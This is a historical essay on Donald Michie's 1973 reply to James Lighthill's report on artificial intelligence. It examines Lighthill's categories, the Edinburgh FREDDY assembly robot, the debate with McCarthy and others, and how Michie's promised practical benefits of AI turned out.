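# Donald Michie's 1973 reply to the Lighthill report and his forecasts for artificial intelligence

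## The Lighthill report and the 1973 paper symposium

Donald Michie (1923–2007) was one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research in Britain. During the Second World War he was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, where he knew Alan Turing. He then became a geneticist before turning to computers. In 1966, according to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, he became director of the University of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. "Machine intelligence" was the Edinburgh name for AI. Michie's group built a research robot called FREDDY. By the early 1970s, Edinburgh and Sussex were the two main British centres for AI research.

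In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of British university science, published a severe assessment of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, followed by comments from four other scientists, the last of them Michie. The volume, *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), is better known as the *Lighthill Report*. In his comment, Michie defended research on robots and listed the practical benefits he expected from AI, but he gave no date for a machine with human-level intelligence. His dated forecasts appeared in a poll he published in the journal *Nature* the same year and in a wager on chess. Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report.

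### Why the SRC asked an outsider

Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work in fluid dynamics. Harper and Powell (2009), in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS*, trace a career close to engineering that included wartime work on supersonic flight, a chair at Manchester, and then five years in charge of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the SRC, asked him for an assessment of AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs".

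The official reason for the report, given in Lighthill's introduction, was that the SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI money from mathematics, engineering and biology. Its specialist committees could judge the parts, but Flowers wanted a view of the whole from someone outside AI who had worked across several disciplines. Bushell adds less official reasons. The SRC worried that British AI was not delivering what its advocates had promised, and both Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for expensive American computers. The Edinburgh department was also quarrelling so badly over administration and access to machines that the university considered moving one of its research groups out.

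Lighthill spent two months on the survey, reading, writing letters and talking to people. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that Lighthill had worked on it for thirty-nine whole days and charged £12.60 for each. Lighthill offered the report as a "highly personal view" of how the subject looked to a lay person, and listed some fifty people whose writings or comments he had drawn on. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that Lighthill referred to no specific papers. This is nearly right, but Lighthill did devote a long postscript to one doctoral thesis.

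Lighthill dated his text July 1972, and the SRC published it in April 1973. That summer the BBC televised a debate on it from the Royal Institution in London. The University of Edinburgh's AIAI dates the debate to June, while the Bodleian Libraries date it to July. The printed version left out everything Lighthill wrote about particular British projects, so readers could not tell whether his harshest judgements applied to the robot work at Edinburgh. Michie asked him this directly in his reply.

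### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI by the motives of the people doing it. Category A stood for advanced automation, work meant to replace people in specific practical tasks such as reading printed characters. He wanted to judge such work by the standards of ordinary engineering, which he thought were high. A British firm had already used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and the regulator had certified it only after the firm showed a failure rate below one in ten million.

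Category C stood for computer-based research on the central nervous system. A scientist working in this category might program a model of the nerve networks in the cerebellum and compare its behaviour with laboratory data. Lighthill placed the category firmly within biology and psychology, and included models of language, memory and vision in it.

The remaining category, B, stood for "bridge" and also for "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device that mimics some human functions without taking over any useful human job. A camera and a mechanical hand that stack coloured blocks would qualify, and so would a chess program, even though it has no body. Since such a machine neither does useful work nor models a real brain, Lighthill thought its main justification had to be what it contributed to A and C.

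This mattered to a funding body because, if the bridge did little to connect A and C, then A belonged with control engineering, C belonged with neurobiology, and there was no coherent field called AI to support. Lighthill expected this split to happen over the following twenty-five years. He still held this view in 1986, when he told an interviewer that he had set out to dampen enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

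### The case against category B

Lighthill found disappointment throughout AI, but he thought categories A and C had some respectable results to offset it, while B had very few. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of plainly different shapes, even against a clean background. Coordinating a mechanical hand with a camera had proved "repellingly formidable", even to roughly the standard an octopus can learn. He wrote that reports of disenchantment had come from all the world's centres for this work, but he cited none of them, and one of the commentators flatly disagreed.

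Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. A program with n options at each step has n^r possible plans of r steps. With ten options per step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans, a million six-step plans and a million million twelve-step plans. Checking a million plans per second, a computer takes one second for six steps, eleven and a half days for twelve, and about thirty-two years for fifteen. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only three more steps in the same time. This is why Lighthill, writing about programs that prove theorems, said that the explosion cancelled out the gains from better computers.

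Programmers got around this problem by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for where a program should look first. One of the commentators gave the example of looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked SRC. Such a rule can fail, but it saves a lot of searching. If a heuristic cuts the ten options at each step to the two most promising, the number of possible plans for a twelve-step problem falls from a trillion to 4,096.

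Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but argued that the rules came from people and that programs did well only where their programmers had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about a narrow problem. His best example, from category A, was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings. He attributed its success to its makers' careful study of that one task. In his view, general problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems.

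Lighthill viewed computer chess in the same way. After about 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. A program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula people had built from their own experience of the game. The machine supplied speed and reliability, but "the intelligence contribution is human", he wrote.

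Hardly anyone disputed that the programs of 1972 depended on knowledge supplied by people. The claim that general systems with a large store of knowledge would stay out of reach had weaker support. It was a projection from past failures, and a count of possible plans cannot establish it, because the count doesn't show how good a heuristic might become or whether a program could learn its own.

The most awkward case for Lighthill was Terry Winograd's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which he discussed in his postscript. Winograd's program could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table, obey commands to move them and ask about ambiguous commands. Some researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their faith in the field. He praised it warmly, but thought its main value was to the psychology of language (category C), and pointed out that a large computer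 could only just manage a slow conversation about a very small world. He argued that extending the method to a wider world would run into the combinatorial explosion again.

### The other three commentators

Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, gave the fullest defence of category B. He wanted the B to stand for "basic" research, with its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they are cheap or used by any brain. On this view, it does not matter that people supply the heuristics, because the research consists of learning how to express and combine them. He thought no one could yet know how far heuristics could make large stores of knowledge manageable, and called Lighthill's doubts "almost an act of faith". He added that Winograd had built on ten years of earlier work in B, and that visitors to MIT would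 find little disenchantment there. But Sutherland did not champion Edinburgh. He judged much of the British work to be about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1,000,000.

Roger Needham, of the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. He argued that many of the useful programming techniques that defenders of AI credited to it were older or had come from elsewhere. But he noticed that Lighthill had mostly passed over the question of whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics. If they exist, B has a subject matter. Needham knew of one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about using estimated distances to search for the shortest path, and doubted that there was much more to find. He called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities,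 and thought it would be equally disastrous to cut them all off or to give them privileged funding.

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, was a theoretical chemist who had moved there in 1967 to study the mind with computers. Bushell puts him firmly on Lighthill's side, and he did agree with Lighthill about robots as technology. He thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could teach about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that study. But he disagreed with Lighthill about the brain, because he expected more from programs that express theories of thinking than from models of nerve tissue. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of B, since the same general problems kept turning up in vision, language and chess. Michie therefore had only one clear ally among the other three commentators, and that ally had a low opinion of British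 AI.

### The dispute over the report's standing

Michie never accepted that the Lighthill report should have guided policy. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) argued that the SRC had not commissioned it. The SRC's own Computing Science Committee had already reviewed the subject, and the governing Council had endorsed and published that review in June 1972. The review named machine intelligence as one of three areas of long-range research that should get more support. By Michie's account, Flowers read a draft of the review and then asked Lighthill for a report on a personal basis. People in the SRC discussed Lighthill's report, but nobody referred it to the Council, so the SRC formally remained committed to its own review.

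The record supports Michie on who commissioned the report. Lighthill wrote that the chairman had decided to commission it, and McCarthy also named Flowers. The timing fits Michie's account less well. Flowers approached Lighthill nine months before the committee's review came out, so the endorsed policy that Lighthill supposedly cut across had not yet been published, though it had been by the time he finished. Lighthill listed the review among the documents that the SRC should weigh alongside his own.

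Archival evidence also raises doubt about the report's independence. Agar shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer before he wrote it. But Agar traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on the noise of air flows for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. He was therefore unlikely to favour research on robots that stacked toy blocks, even without the SRC's steer.

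Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie, directly or at second hand, because they so closely resemble a diagram in the survey of British computing that Michie carried out for the SRC in 1964. The diagram was shaped like a dumbbell, with "Advanced Computer Science and Automation" (A) at one end and "Computer-based CNS Research" (C) at the other. Michie called the bar between them a bridge and marked it with a question mark. He meant it only as a channel of communication between the two sides, and he placed machine intelligence inside A, close to the bar. Lighthill turned the bar into a category of research and put the robots there.

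## Michie's defence of robots as experiments, and what FREDDY did

Michie's eight-page reply closes the volume by Lighthill and colleagues. It opens with a 1953 remark by the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes that some people, in their passion to deny that machines can think, attack designers for claims the designers never made. Michie then argues that category B is a catch-all that doesn't describe any real line of research. Lighthill had put computer chess in category B but parcel-packing robots in category A.

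### Five questions about Lighthill's method

Michie asked five questions about the report. Had Lighthill surveyed the field thoroughly and invited the views of its international leaders? Had he overcome his inexperience and professional biases? Had he given references that others could check? Would computer scientists accept the A-B-C scheme? And did he mean his verdict on robots to cover British work? If he did, shouldn't he have said so, and asked to see the robotics when he visited Edinburgh?

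Michie answered only the first in print and referred readers to an unpublished critique for the rest. He wrote that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, such as McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nils Nilsson. Their names were among the fifty in the report only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie thought this a serious gap because the United States had pioneered the field and supported at least twenty times as much work in it as Britain did.

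The evidence supports Michie. The people Agar names from Lighthill's contact list all worked in Britain, and McCarthy also took the fifty names to be authors Lighthill had read. In May 1973 Nilsson and ten other researchers at American institutions wrote to Flowers. The omission mattered because Lighthill had claimed that reports from all the world's centres were disenchanting, but it doesn't show that his verdict was wrong.

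### The wind-tunnel comparison

Michie began his main argument with a question he found implicit in the report, which was what is left of AI if you take away A and C. Lighthill's answer was building robots, while Michie's was "intelligence theory", by which he meant attempts to work out the design principles of intelligent systems, natural or artificial.

On this view a robot is test equipment, like a wind tunnel. Aircraft engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas about the flow of air, and the same ideas help to explain how birds fly. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. Michie argued that the bridge between automation and brain research would likewise be a theory of intelligence, and that robots would be used to test parts of it. He expected Lighthill, a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, to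 be among the first to agree about the wind tunnels.

Michie admitted that the theory was at a primitive stage. To show that it existed, he listed a dozen results and methods under problem-solving, recognition and learning. They included theorems about guided search, ways of ignoring unpromising branches in a game, and methods for forming concepts from examples and counter-examples. He argued that chess and robots were worth studying because a single hard problem made researchers combine problem-solving, recognition and learning in one working program. He called such an experiment a "forcing function" for new programming techniques.

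He explained the difficulty of robotics more fully in two articles that February. *New Scientist* published "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed" on the 22nd, and *Nature* published the longer "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" the next day. In the *Nature* article, Michie (1973) wrote that robotics looks like the simplest kind of AI but is really the most complex. People spend most of their waking lives practising how to move about and handle things, so everyone is a grandmaster at it and doesn't notice how hard it is.

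His example was the "blind hand" problem, which his colleague Robin Popplestone devised. It involves a robot hand that can neither see nor feel, some objects, and two places called "here" and "there". The hand can go to either place, let go of what it holds, or pick up a random object from where it is. At the start everything at "here" is red, and the hand has to get something red to "there". The solution is to let go, go here, pick up an object, and go there. But to derive this by formal logic, a programmer also has to state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that letting go of one object does not move the others. Michie wrote that these extra statements made automatic deduction unmanageable even in this tiny world.

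### Whether the argument answers Lighthill

The wind-tunnel comparison is a good reply to Lighthill's description of the work. A robot that stacks blocks can be worth building without doing a useful job, just as a wind tunnel can be without carrying passengers. The comparison is a much weaker reply to the charge of poor results. Wind tunnels are valuable because their measurements can correct a theory, which engineers then use to predict how a new wing will behave. Michie needed an example of a robot experiment that had corrected a theory in this way, but he does not describe one. Most of the items on his list are methods or topics of study, and he does not indicate how well they worked. He also assumed that there was a common theory for robots to test, which he needed to prove because Lighthill doubted it.

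Michie's advice on funding made this harder to defend. He wanted the SRC's Engineering Board to fund AI that leaned towards automation, and its Science Board to fund AI that leaned towards the brain. He reasoned that computer scientists ignorant of psychology, and psychologists ignorant of computing, kept making important contributions. This division of funding is close to the split that Lighthill predicted, and it fits badly with the idea that a single science underlies both. By 1990 Michie's view had changed a great deal, and he wrote that each side needed the other's specialist knowledge and that AI was the bridge between them.

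In his 1973 reply, Michie also proposed that researchers choose their own problems and that the SRC judge them by whether they advanced the state of programming and produced more expressive computer languages. This was a practical test that outsiders could at least check. It also explains why the reply ends by requesting an American computer, the DEC System 10. The big American laboratories had a growing stock of AI software for it, and British machines had nothing comparable.

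Sutherland gave a better scientific reason for building robots. A person who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done most of the work of seeing. Researchers can discover what they have overlooked only by building a machine that takes its input directly from the world and acts on it. His example was the problem of "dirty pictures". People had not realised how messy camera images of solid objects were until they tried to make machines interpret them.

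Sutherland's argument addresses a point in Lighthill's report that Michie did not discuss. Lighthill had noted that many theorists thought they could study robot reasoning without a physical robot. The blind hand problem tends to support their view, because anyone can work on it with pencil and paper.

### How FREDDY assembled a toy car

Michie's reply never mentions FREDDY. As founder of the Edinburgh group, he thought it inappropriate to defend British AI himself, and referred readers to an assessment by Nilsson. Bushell nonetheless describes the reply as an impassioned defence of the work at Edinburgh.

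FREDDY's most ambitious task was to assemble toys from a heap of parts. Ambler, Barrow and colleagues reported it briefly in a conference paper, *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (1973), and fully in *A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly* (1975). Lighthill had finished his text before either appeared. As late as February 1973, Michie credited the Edinburgh programs in his *Nature* article only with packing simple objects, identifying a few things by sight and stacking rings on pegs.

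The robot had one mechanical hand, which could move up and down, turn, and rotate an object held between its palms. A table slid underneath to bring objects to the hand, which was simpler to build than a travelling arm. Sensors in the hand measured its grip, the weight of an object and any twisting force. One television camera viewed the table from an angle and another from directly above. Several users shared time on the main computer, which had about 384 kilobytes of memory.

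An operator first dumped the parts on the table. The angled camera located them, and the overhead camera took a closer picture of each. If the program recognised a part, the hand moved it to a set position in a clear area. The program treated anything else as a heap and started with the smallest. Popplestone, one of the programmers, describes three tactics in *The Versatile Assembly Program*. The robot looked for something sticking out that it could grasp, then tried to grab the whole heap, and finally bulldozed through it. According to Ambler and colleagues, this always worked if they left the machine running long enough.

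The second stage used no vision. To build the car, the hand clamped a wheel in a simple vice and pushed an axle into it. It turned the car body upside down, fitted the axle, and did the same with a second wheel and axle. Then it held the body against a wall and pushed on the other two wheels. To find a hole, the hand tapped in a spiral until the part moved forward, then nudged it sideways to check that it was in. The spiral covered a square only four millimetres wide, so the part had to be almost in place before the search began.

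### Recognition by graph matching

The program reduced each overhead picture to an outline and any holes, and divided the outline into straight and curved segments. It recorded the length and curvature of each segment, and the distances and angles between segments. The result was a mathematical graph, a set of points joined by links.

To compare a new outline with a stored one, the program listed every plausible pairing of a segment in the picture with a segment in memory, then checked which pairings could be true together. If it paired one segment with the roof of the car and another with the bonnet, the two pairings were compatible only if the segments lay at about the same distance and angle from each other as the stored roof and bonnet. The best match was the largest set of mutually compatible pairings, which mathematicians call a clique. This method could still recognise a part when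 the camera missed an edge or merged two edges into one.

Searching for cliques is subject to the combinatorial explosion. In the worst case, n pairings can produce 3^(n/3) cliques that cannot be extended, which is 59,049 for thirty pairings and about 3.5 billion for sixty. The programmers kept the numbers down by checking in stages. If a bright patch was too small to be a car body, the program rejected it without analysing its outline. Careful design could therefore contain the explosion for a kit of about a dozen parts, but FREDDY provides no evidence about whether the same approach would work in a much larger world.

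### Results and failures

Showing FREDDY half a dozen new parts and teaching it to lay them out took about two hours, and programming the assembly took about four more. FREDDY then took an hour or two to find the parts and build a toy, and it succeeded about nine times out of ten. Given the seven parts of the car and the six parts of a ship in a single heap, it built both.

The University of Edinburgh's *Freddy, the Famous Scottish Robot* gives a much longer time, about 16 hours for the car and the boat together, and attributes it to the robot's slow movements. Ambler and colleagues gave no separate time for the mixed heap, so the two figures may describe different tasks, but doubling the number of parts would hardly explain such a large difference.

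In his *Nature* article, Michie had listed seven things that a minimal "integrated cognitive system" should be able to do. He thought complete working models, at the most primitive level, were not very far off. FREDDY met only some of the requirements:

| Requirement | FREDDY's assembly system |
|---|---|
| Represent its surroundings internally | Yes when laying out parts, no when assembling them |
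| Use that representation to plan | Only to choose an empty space for a part |
| Look for information and change course accordingly | Yes when laying out parts, by touch alone when assembling |
| Recover from errors | Yes when laying out parts, only small errors of position when assembling |
| Cope with a complex, disorderly environment | Jumbled heaps, but of light-coloured parts on a dark table |
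| Accept new goals and work out how to reach them | No, a programmer wrote each assembly sequence |
| Learn from past successes and failures | No, though it learned the shapes of parts from examples |

Assembly was the weakest stage. The program could not recover if the hand lost hold of a part, and it could not recognise a half-built toy or take one apart. The programmers had also avoided nearly all the problems of three-dimensional shape.

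But the project did produce the kind of evidence that Michie's reply lacked. The programmers had put light parts on a dark table, hoping that simple template matching would be enough. It failed because camera distortion and perspective made the images a small example of Sutherland's "dirty pictures", and the programmers had to develop structured descriptions instead.

While writing the system, Ambler and colleagues had sometimes thought that an advanced language such as PLANNER or CONNIVER would help. Once it was finished, they concluded that it would hardly have used what those languages offered. A simple loop that kept checking the state of the table and picking the most suitable next job worked well. They suggested that AI had perhaps put too much emphasis on planning and too little on "doing". Michie's reply had named both languages among the facilities that every AI worker should be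 able to take for granted. FREDDY thus served roughly the same purpose as a wind tunnel, as test equipment that can produce results its owner didn't expect.

The results were mixed on Lighthill's specific complaints. FREDDY took an hour or two to assemble a toy car, even under easy lighting conditions, which supports what he said about the demands of robot vision. People also supplied all the knowledge of how to assemble the toys, as he would have predicted. But the machine made its own descriptions of the parts from examples, and people could teach it to assemble a new kit in about a day. The whole system took about four person-years to write.

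### What Lighthill saw, and when the project ended

Michie gave two different accounts of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh. The fifth question in his 1973 reply implies that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In 1990 Michie wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but did not want the project leaders to operate it or explain it to him. The later account is more detailed, but it was published seventeen years after the first. In both, Lighthill never saw FREDDY working. He did have some connection to the project, because his list of fifty names includes Harry Barrow, Rod Burstall and Popplestone, three of the five people who wrote the assembly system.

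The sources also disagree about when the project ended. Michie dated its "axeing" to February 1973, which would be two months before the SRC published Lighthill's report. Other histories say the robot's second version ran from 1973 to about 1976, and the University of Edinburgh puts FREDDY's end in 1981. In the 1975 article, Ambler and colleagues called their old Department of Machine Intelligence "now defunct", but they were writing from Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence and said that work on three-dimensional shape was in progress. The dates probably differ because Michie's project lost its support in February 1973 while others at Edinburgh went on using the robot.

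### The televised debate and McCarthy's review

The BBC debate that summer was about robots. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, names Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory as the other speakers. Gregory had worked with Michie at Edinburgh until 1970 and had influenced the thinking behind FREDDY. This time the argument included FREDDY. It and Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, were the examples of what intelligent robots could then do. McCarthy (1974) wrote in a letter that the BBC had edited the debate fairly.

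McCarthy prepared a more direct attack on the A-B-C scheme than Michie's. In his debate notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He wrote that Lighthill had not even recognised this as a proposition to refute.

In his published review, McCarthy argued that the methods needed to solve a problem depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If so, AI has a subject of its own, separate from automation and brain science. McCarthy also gave an example of an experiment correcting a theory. The first chess programmers assumed, as Lighthill still did, that most of the skill lay in the formula for scoring positions, but experience with the programs showed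 that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered more.

He also answered Lighthill's example of automatic landing. Conventional engineering works there because radio signals give the aircraft's exact position and the runway is guaranteed to be clear, but landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI. McCarthy admitted that the techniques were not nearly ready for the comparable problem of driving a car in an uncontrolled environment.

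McCarthy did complain that the field suffered from a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers get a computer to do something new and publish the fact without explaining how the program works or what they learned from it. Michie's list of achievements was open to a similar complaint, but the 1975 paper on FREDDY explained the mechanisms, the failures and the abandoned methods.

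## The practical benefits Michie promised, and what followed

In his reply, Michie said that AI could bring Britain considerable economic benefit in two ways. It would relieve programmers and the systems analysts who worked out what an organisation needed from a computer. It would also let Britain take on new and more complex applications in competition with other countries. He called these long-term advantages and gave no date for either.

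In his reply in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, Michie divided the work in progress into two groups. The first was useful applications: automatic assembly and other jobs for robots, analysis of mass spectra, planning of chemical syntheses, and balancing of assembly lines. The second was AI's contribution to computing: programs that understand language, "semi-automatic programming" and more powerful programming languages. A poll he published that year included a question about how soon industry would benefit, but the reply contains only one target date, 1977, for a software project.

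Longuet-Higgins argued in the same volume that anyone proposing a technological project should state what it would achieve, what it would cost and how likely it was to succeed. Michie's list gave only the aims. It set no deadlines, but it can still be judged by whether each benefit arrived and whether the methods he favoured produced it.

### Automatic assembly

FREDDY assembled its toys by following a list of hand positions that a programmer had worked out one by one. This was tedious, and a list for one toy was little use for another. Two of FREDDY's programmers, Robin Popplestone and Pat Ambler, worked with Ilona Bellos on a language called RAPT, in which the programmer described how the parts should fit together. They based its grammar on APT, an existing language for controlling machine tools, so that people used to that work could adapt easily (Popplestone, Ambler and Bellos, *RAPT*,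 1978).

A RAPT programmer could tell the robot to put its left palm against the left side of a block, or to line up a hole with the axis of a peg, and the system calculated the positions. A loose block can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, which gives six quantities to determine. Resting one face flat on a table leaves three, because the block can still slide in two directions and turn about a vertical axis. Pushing a second face flat against a wall leaves only the slide along the wall, and pushing a third face against another wall fixes the block's position. Ambler (2009) explains in *Robot memories* that the first version of RAPT turned such relations into equations and solved them, while a later version reasoned about the geometric constraints.

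By 1980 the group had connected RAPT to computer models of solid objects, and it later added vision. In the mid-1980s the group tried to make RAPT allow for error, since real parts vary slightly in size and a robot hand never stops exactly where it should. A planner that prepares for every error has to consider how each one could affect the later steps. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Assembly Robotics Group* (2000), the attempt failed because of a combinatorial explosion, the obstacle Lighthill had emphasised in 1972.

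Researchers at Edinburgh responded with SOMASS, a system that first ran in 1985. Its planner made no allowance for errors, which a separate program handled as they arose, for example by letting a part slide until it settled against its neighbours. The first version had no sensors, but it could assemble seven bent pieces into a cube in dozens of ways. By 1990 it could find parts with a camera without being given the camera's exact position. FREDDY's programmers had concluded that they should give less attention to planning and more to "doing", and SOMASS took that lesson further.

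RAPT and SOMASS support Michie's view that robot experiments can correct ideas about intelligence, but they are weaker evidence for his economic promise. In 2000, the University of Edinburgh still considered repeating FREDDY's assembly task with modern tools a fairly complex and ambitious project.

Industry mostly took a different approach. An operator could guide a robot arm through a motion once and the arm would repeat it, which was good enough for spot welding, painting and simple handling. Assembly was harder because the robot might have to respond to a part in the wrong place, but engineers could avoid much of that problem by making every part arrive in the same position. The University of Edinburgh's undated *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* notes that commercial assembly robots still used programmed sequences of positions, the method that had made FREDDY so hard to program.

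Millions of industrial robots now work in factories, but their number alone is weak evidence for Michie's case, because a robot that repeats a fixed motion is the kind of advanced automation Lighthill was willing to support. Better evidence comes from the smaller class of robots that use cameras to pick jumbled parts out of a bin, and from newer robots that learn to handle unfamiliar objects from recorded demonstrations. These machines do what Michie hoped for, but many of them rely on neural networks trained on large amounts of data, whereas RAPT relied on explicit geometry. FREDDY is a partial precedent for learning from data, since it learned the shapes of the parts it handled from examples.

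### Relief for programmers

In 1973 a person who wanted a computer to do something new usually had to explain it to a specialist, who turned the explanation into detailed instructions. Michie wanted to make it easier for a user to "get computing systems to understand what he means". The methods Michie listed included three "ultra-high level" programming languages, PLANNER, SAIL and CONNIVER.

PLANNER, from MIT, let a programmer state a goal and some rules for reaching goals of that kind. If the goal is to put a red block on a green one, a rule might require the top of the green block to be clear, which becomes a new goal with its own rules. The system tries the rules automatically, and if one fails it backtracks, returning to its last choice and trying another. The programmer does not have to write out the search, but the computer can waste a lot of time revisiting choices unrelated to the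 failure. CONNIVER, also from MIT, gave the programmer more control over the search. SAIL, from Stanford, added a store of linked facts to a more conventional language.

All three still required someone to know the relevant rules and write them down. They could shorten a program, but could not work out from a loose description what an ordinary user wanted. They were also less useful for FREDDY than its programmers had expected.

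The most successful language of this general type was Prolog, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer searches for an answer. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, trace its logical basis to a proof method that Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner published in 1971. Edinburgh researchers later used Prolog to write MECHO, the largest Prolog program of its time, which solved school-level mechanics problems stated in English or in formal logic. MECHO shows that such a language could help a computer understand a user, but only about a narrow subject whose rules people had already supplied.

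By 1990 Michie had come to doubt that experts could supply the rules. He pointed out that a skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but needs several minutes to write the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard. The typist has a skill but cannot readily describe it. Asking experts to explain what they do is therefore a poor way to build a program, so Michie recommended having the computer work out the rules from records of their decisions.

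He reported that firms were already making money from this method, which he called structured induction. One system, installed for Siemens, contained more than 30,000 rules. He also wrote that programmers using the method usually produced over 100 lines of installed code a day. He gave no measurements for this rate, and he was promoting the method. The argument about the typist does not depend on the rate, however.

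Large language models have since delivered much of what Michie wanted in 1973. They write working programs from requests in ordinary English, and programmers use them every day. They learned to do this from enormous collections of text and existing code, so nobody first had to state the rules of good programming. This approach is closer to Michie's position in 1990 than to PLANNER or CONNIVER.

His 1973 reply did hint at this. He explained "semi-automatic programming" as "teachable systems" and listed learning from examples among AI methods. But although he was right about the benefit, he was mostly wrong about how it would come. He proposed judging researchers partly by whether they introduced more expressive programming languages, and those languages were not what finally let people program in English.

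### Chemistry and assembly lines

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts them by mass. The chemist then works out which molecule they came from. DENDRAL could already do this for some compounds in 1973, so Michie was describing work in progress more than making a forecast. Chemists now routinely use software to interpret spectra, often by comparing a new spectrum with a library of known ones. The promise came true, but it didn't settle Michie's dispute with Lighthill, because Lighthill had already praised DENDRAL and put it in category A.

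Synthesis planning is the problem of finding a series of reactions that makes a chosen compound. A program can start from the compound and work backwards to ingredients that a chemist can buy. The number of possible routes multiplies with every step back, so this is another case of the combinatorial explosion. Chemists now have programs that find useful routes, some using rules that chemists wrote and others using neural networks trained on published reactions. Michie's methods were more successful here than in programming, because guided search, one of the first items on his list of AI's results, is still central to synthesis planning. Lighthill was also right that success would depend on detailed chemical knowledge.

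Edinburgh later contributed to chemistry as well. Jim Howe, who headed the university's AI department from 1977 to 1996, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that a program for helping mechanical engineers with their designs was successfully extended to the design of small drug molecules.

The last application on Michie's list, assembly-line balancing, means dividing jobs among workstations so that none holds up the others. Factories use software for this too, but operations researchers had been studying the problem since the 1950s, so this application is poor evidence of a benefit that only AI could provide.

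### The benefits Michie said AI had already produced

Michie also supported his case with ideas that had spread from AI to the rest of computing. The first was list processing, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon devised for their AI programs. A list-processing program stores each item with the location of the next one, so it can insert or remove items without moving the others in memory. The second was the conditional expression, which gives one value if a condition is true and another if it is false. McCarthy had used it in LISP, a language for AI work, and suggested it for ALGOL 60, an influential general-purpose language. Many programming languages now have a version of it.

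His third example was Edinburgh's own language, POP-2, designed by Popplestone and Rod Burstall. Michie noted that it ran on five main ranges of computer and had proved useful outside AI. In 1969 he and Howe had set up a company to sell it, which Howe thinks was probably the world's first to come out of AI research. The company failed because development cost more than the market would pay, but its systems stayed in use in British industry and universities for a decade or more.

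In the same volume, Needham challenged this kind of argument. He said that backtracking was very old, that structured programming owed nothing to AI, and that programmers had stored knowledge as procedures almost since programming began. He called list processing "excellent for rich people with complicated programs to write", because it made heavy demands on expensive computers. He credited AI researchers with packaging such techniques attractively and building them into languages, but did not believe that side effects could justify research in category B.

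Needham was answering Sutherland's defence of AI, and most of his examples are not on Michie's list. He did not deny that list processing came from AI, and he said nothing about conditional expressions or POP-2. Michie's claims about who invented what therefore hold up fairly well. The objection about justification is harder to dismiss. All three of Michie's examples came from work on programming, and none required building a robot. They help defend AI in general against the charge that it produced nothing useful, but do little to justify the robotics research that Lighthill had attacked.

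### The DEC System 10 and the plan for 1977

Michie thought British AI's international standing in the late 1970s would depend heavily on its software, so he wanted to import the DEC System 10. He said that asking AI researchers to make do with general scientific software was like asking plasma physicists who lacked fusion equipment to borrow particle accelerators. Sutherland also supported importing the computer.

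But the import was only the first step in Michie's plan. He proposed that Britain develop operating systems, languages and other tools to make its own new computers suitable for AI. British researchers would also get immediate access to overseas programs, either through a link to the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, or by making a British computer imitate an American one. The target of reaching full speed by about 1977 depended on funding, and Michie wrote that preparatory studies could usefully begin at once to meet it.

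Edinburgh did get the American machine. Ambler recalls that a shared DEC-10, which a computing centre in Edinburgh ran for the research council, replaced the British ICL 4130 that had controlled FREDDY. It was in use by 1978, when Popplestone and colleagues reported running RAPT on it. By then, Edinburgh researchers had been writing software for this type of machine for several years. David Warren wrote a user's guide to Prolog on the DEC-10, *EPILOG[400,400]* (Warren, 1974), the year after the paper symposium, and his *PROLOG to DEC 10 Machine Code Compiler* (Warren, 1975) followed in September 1975.

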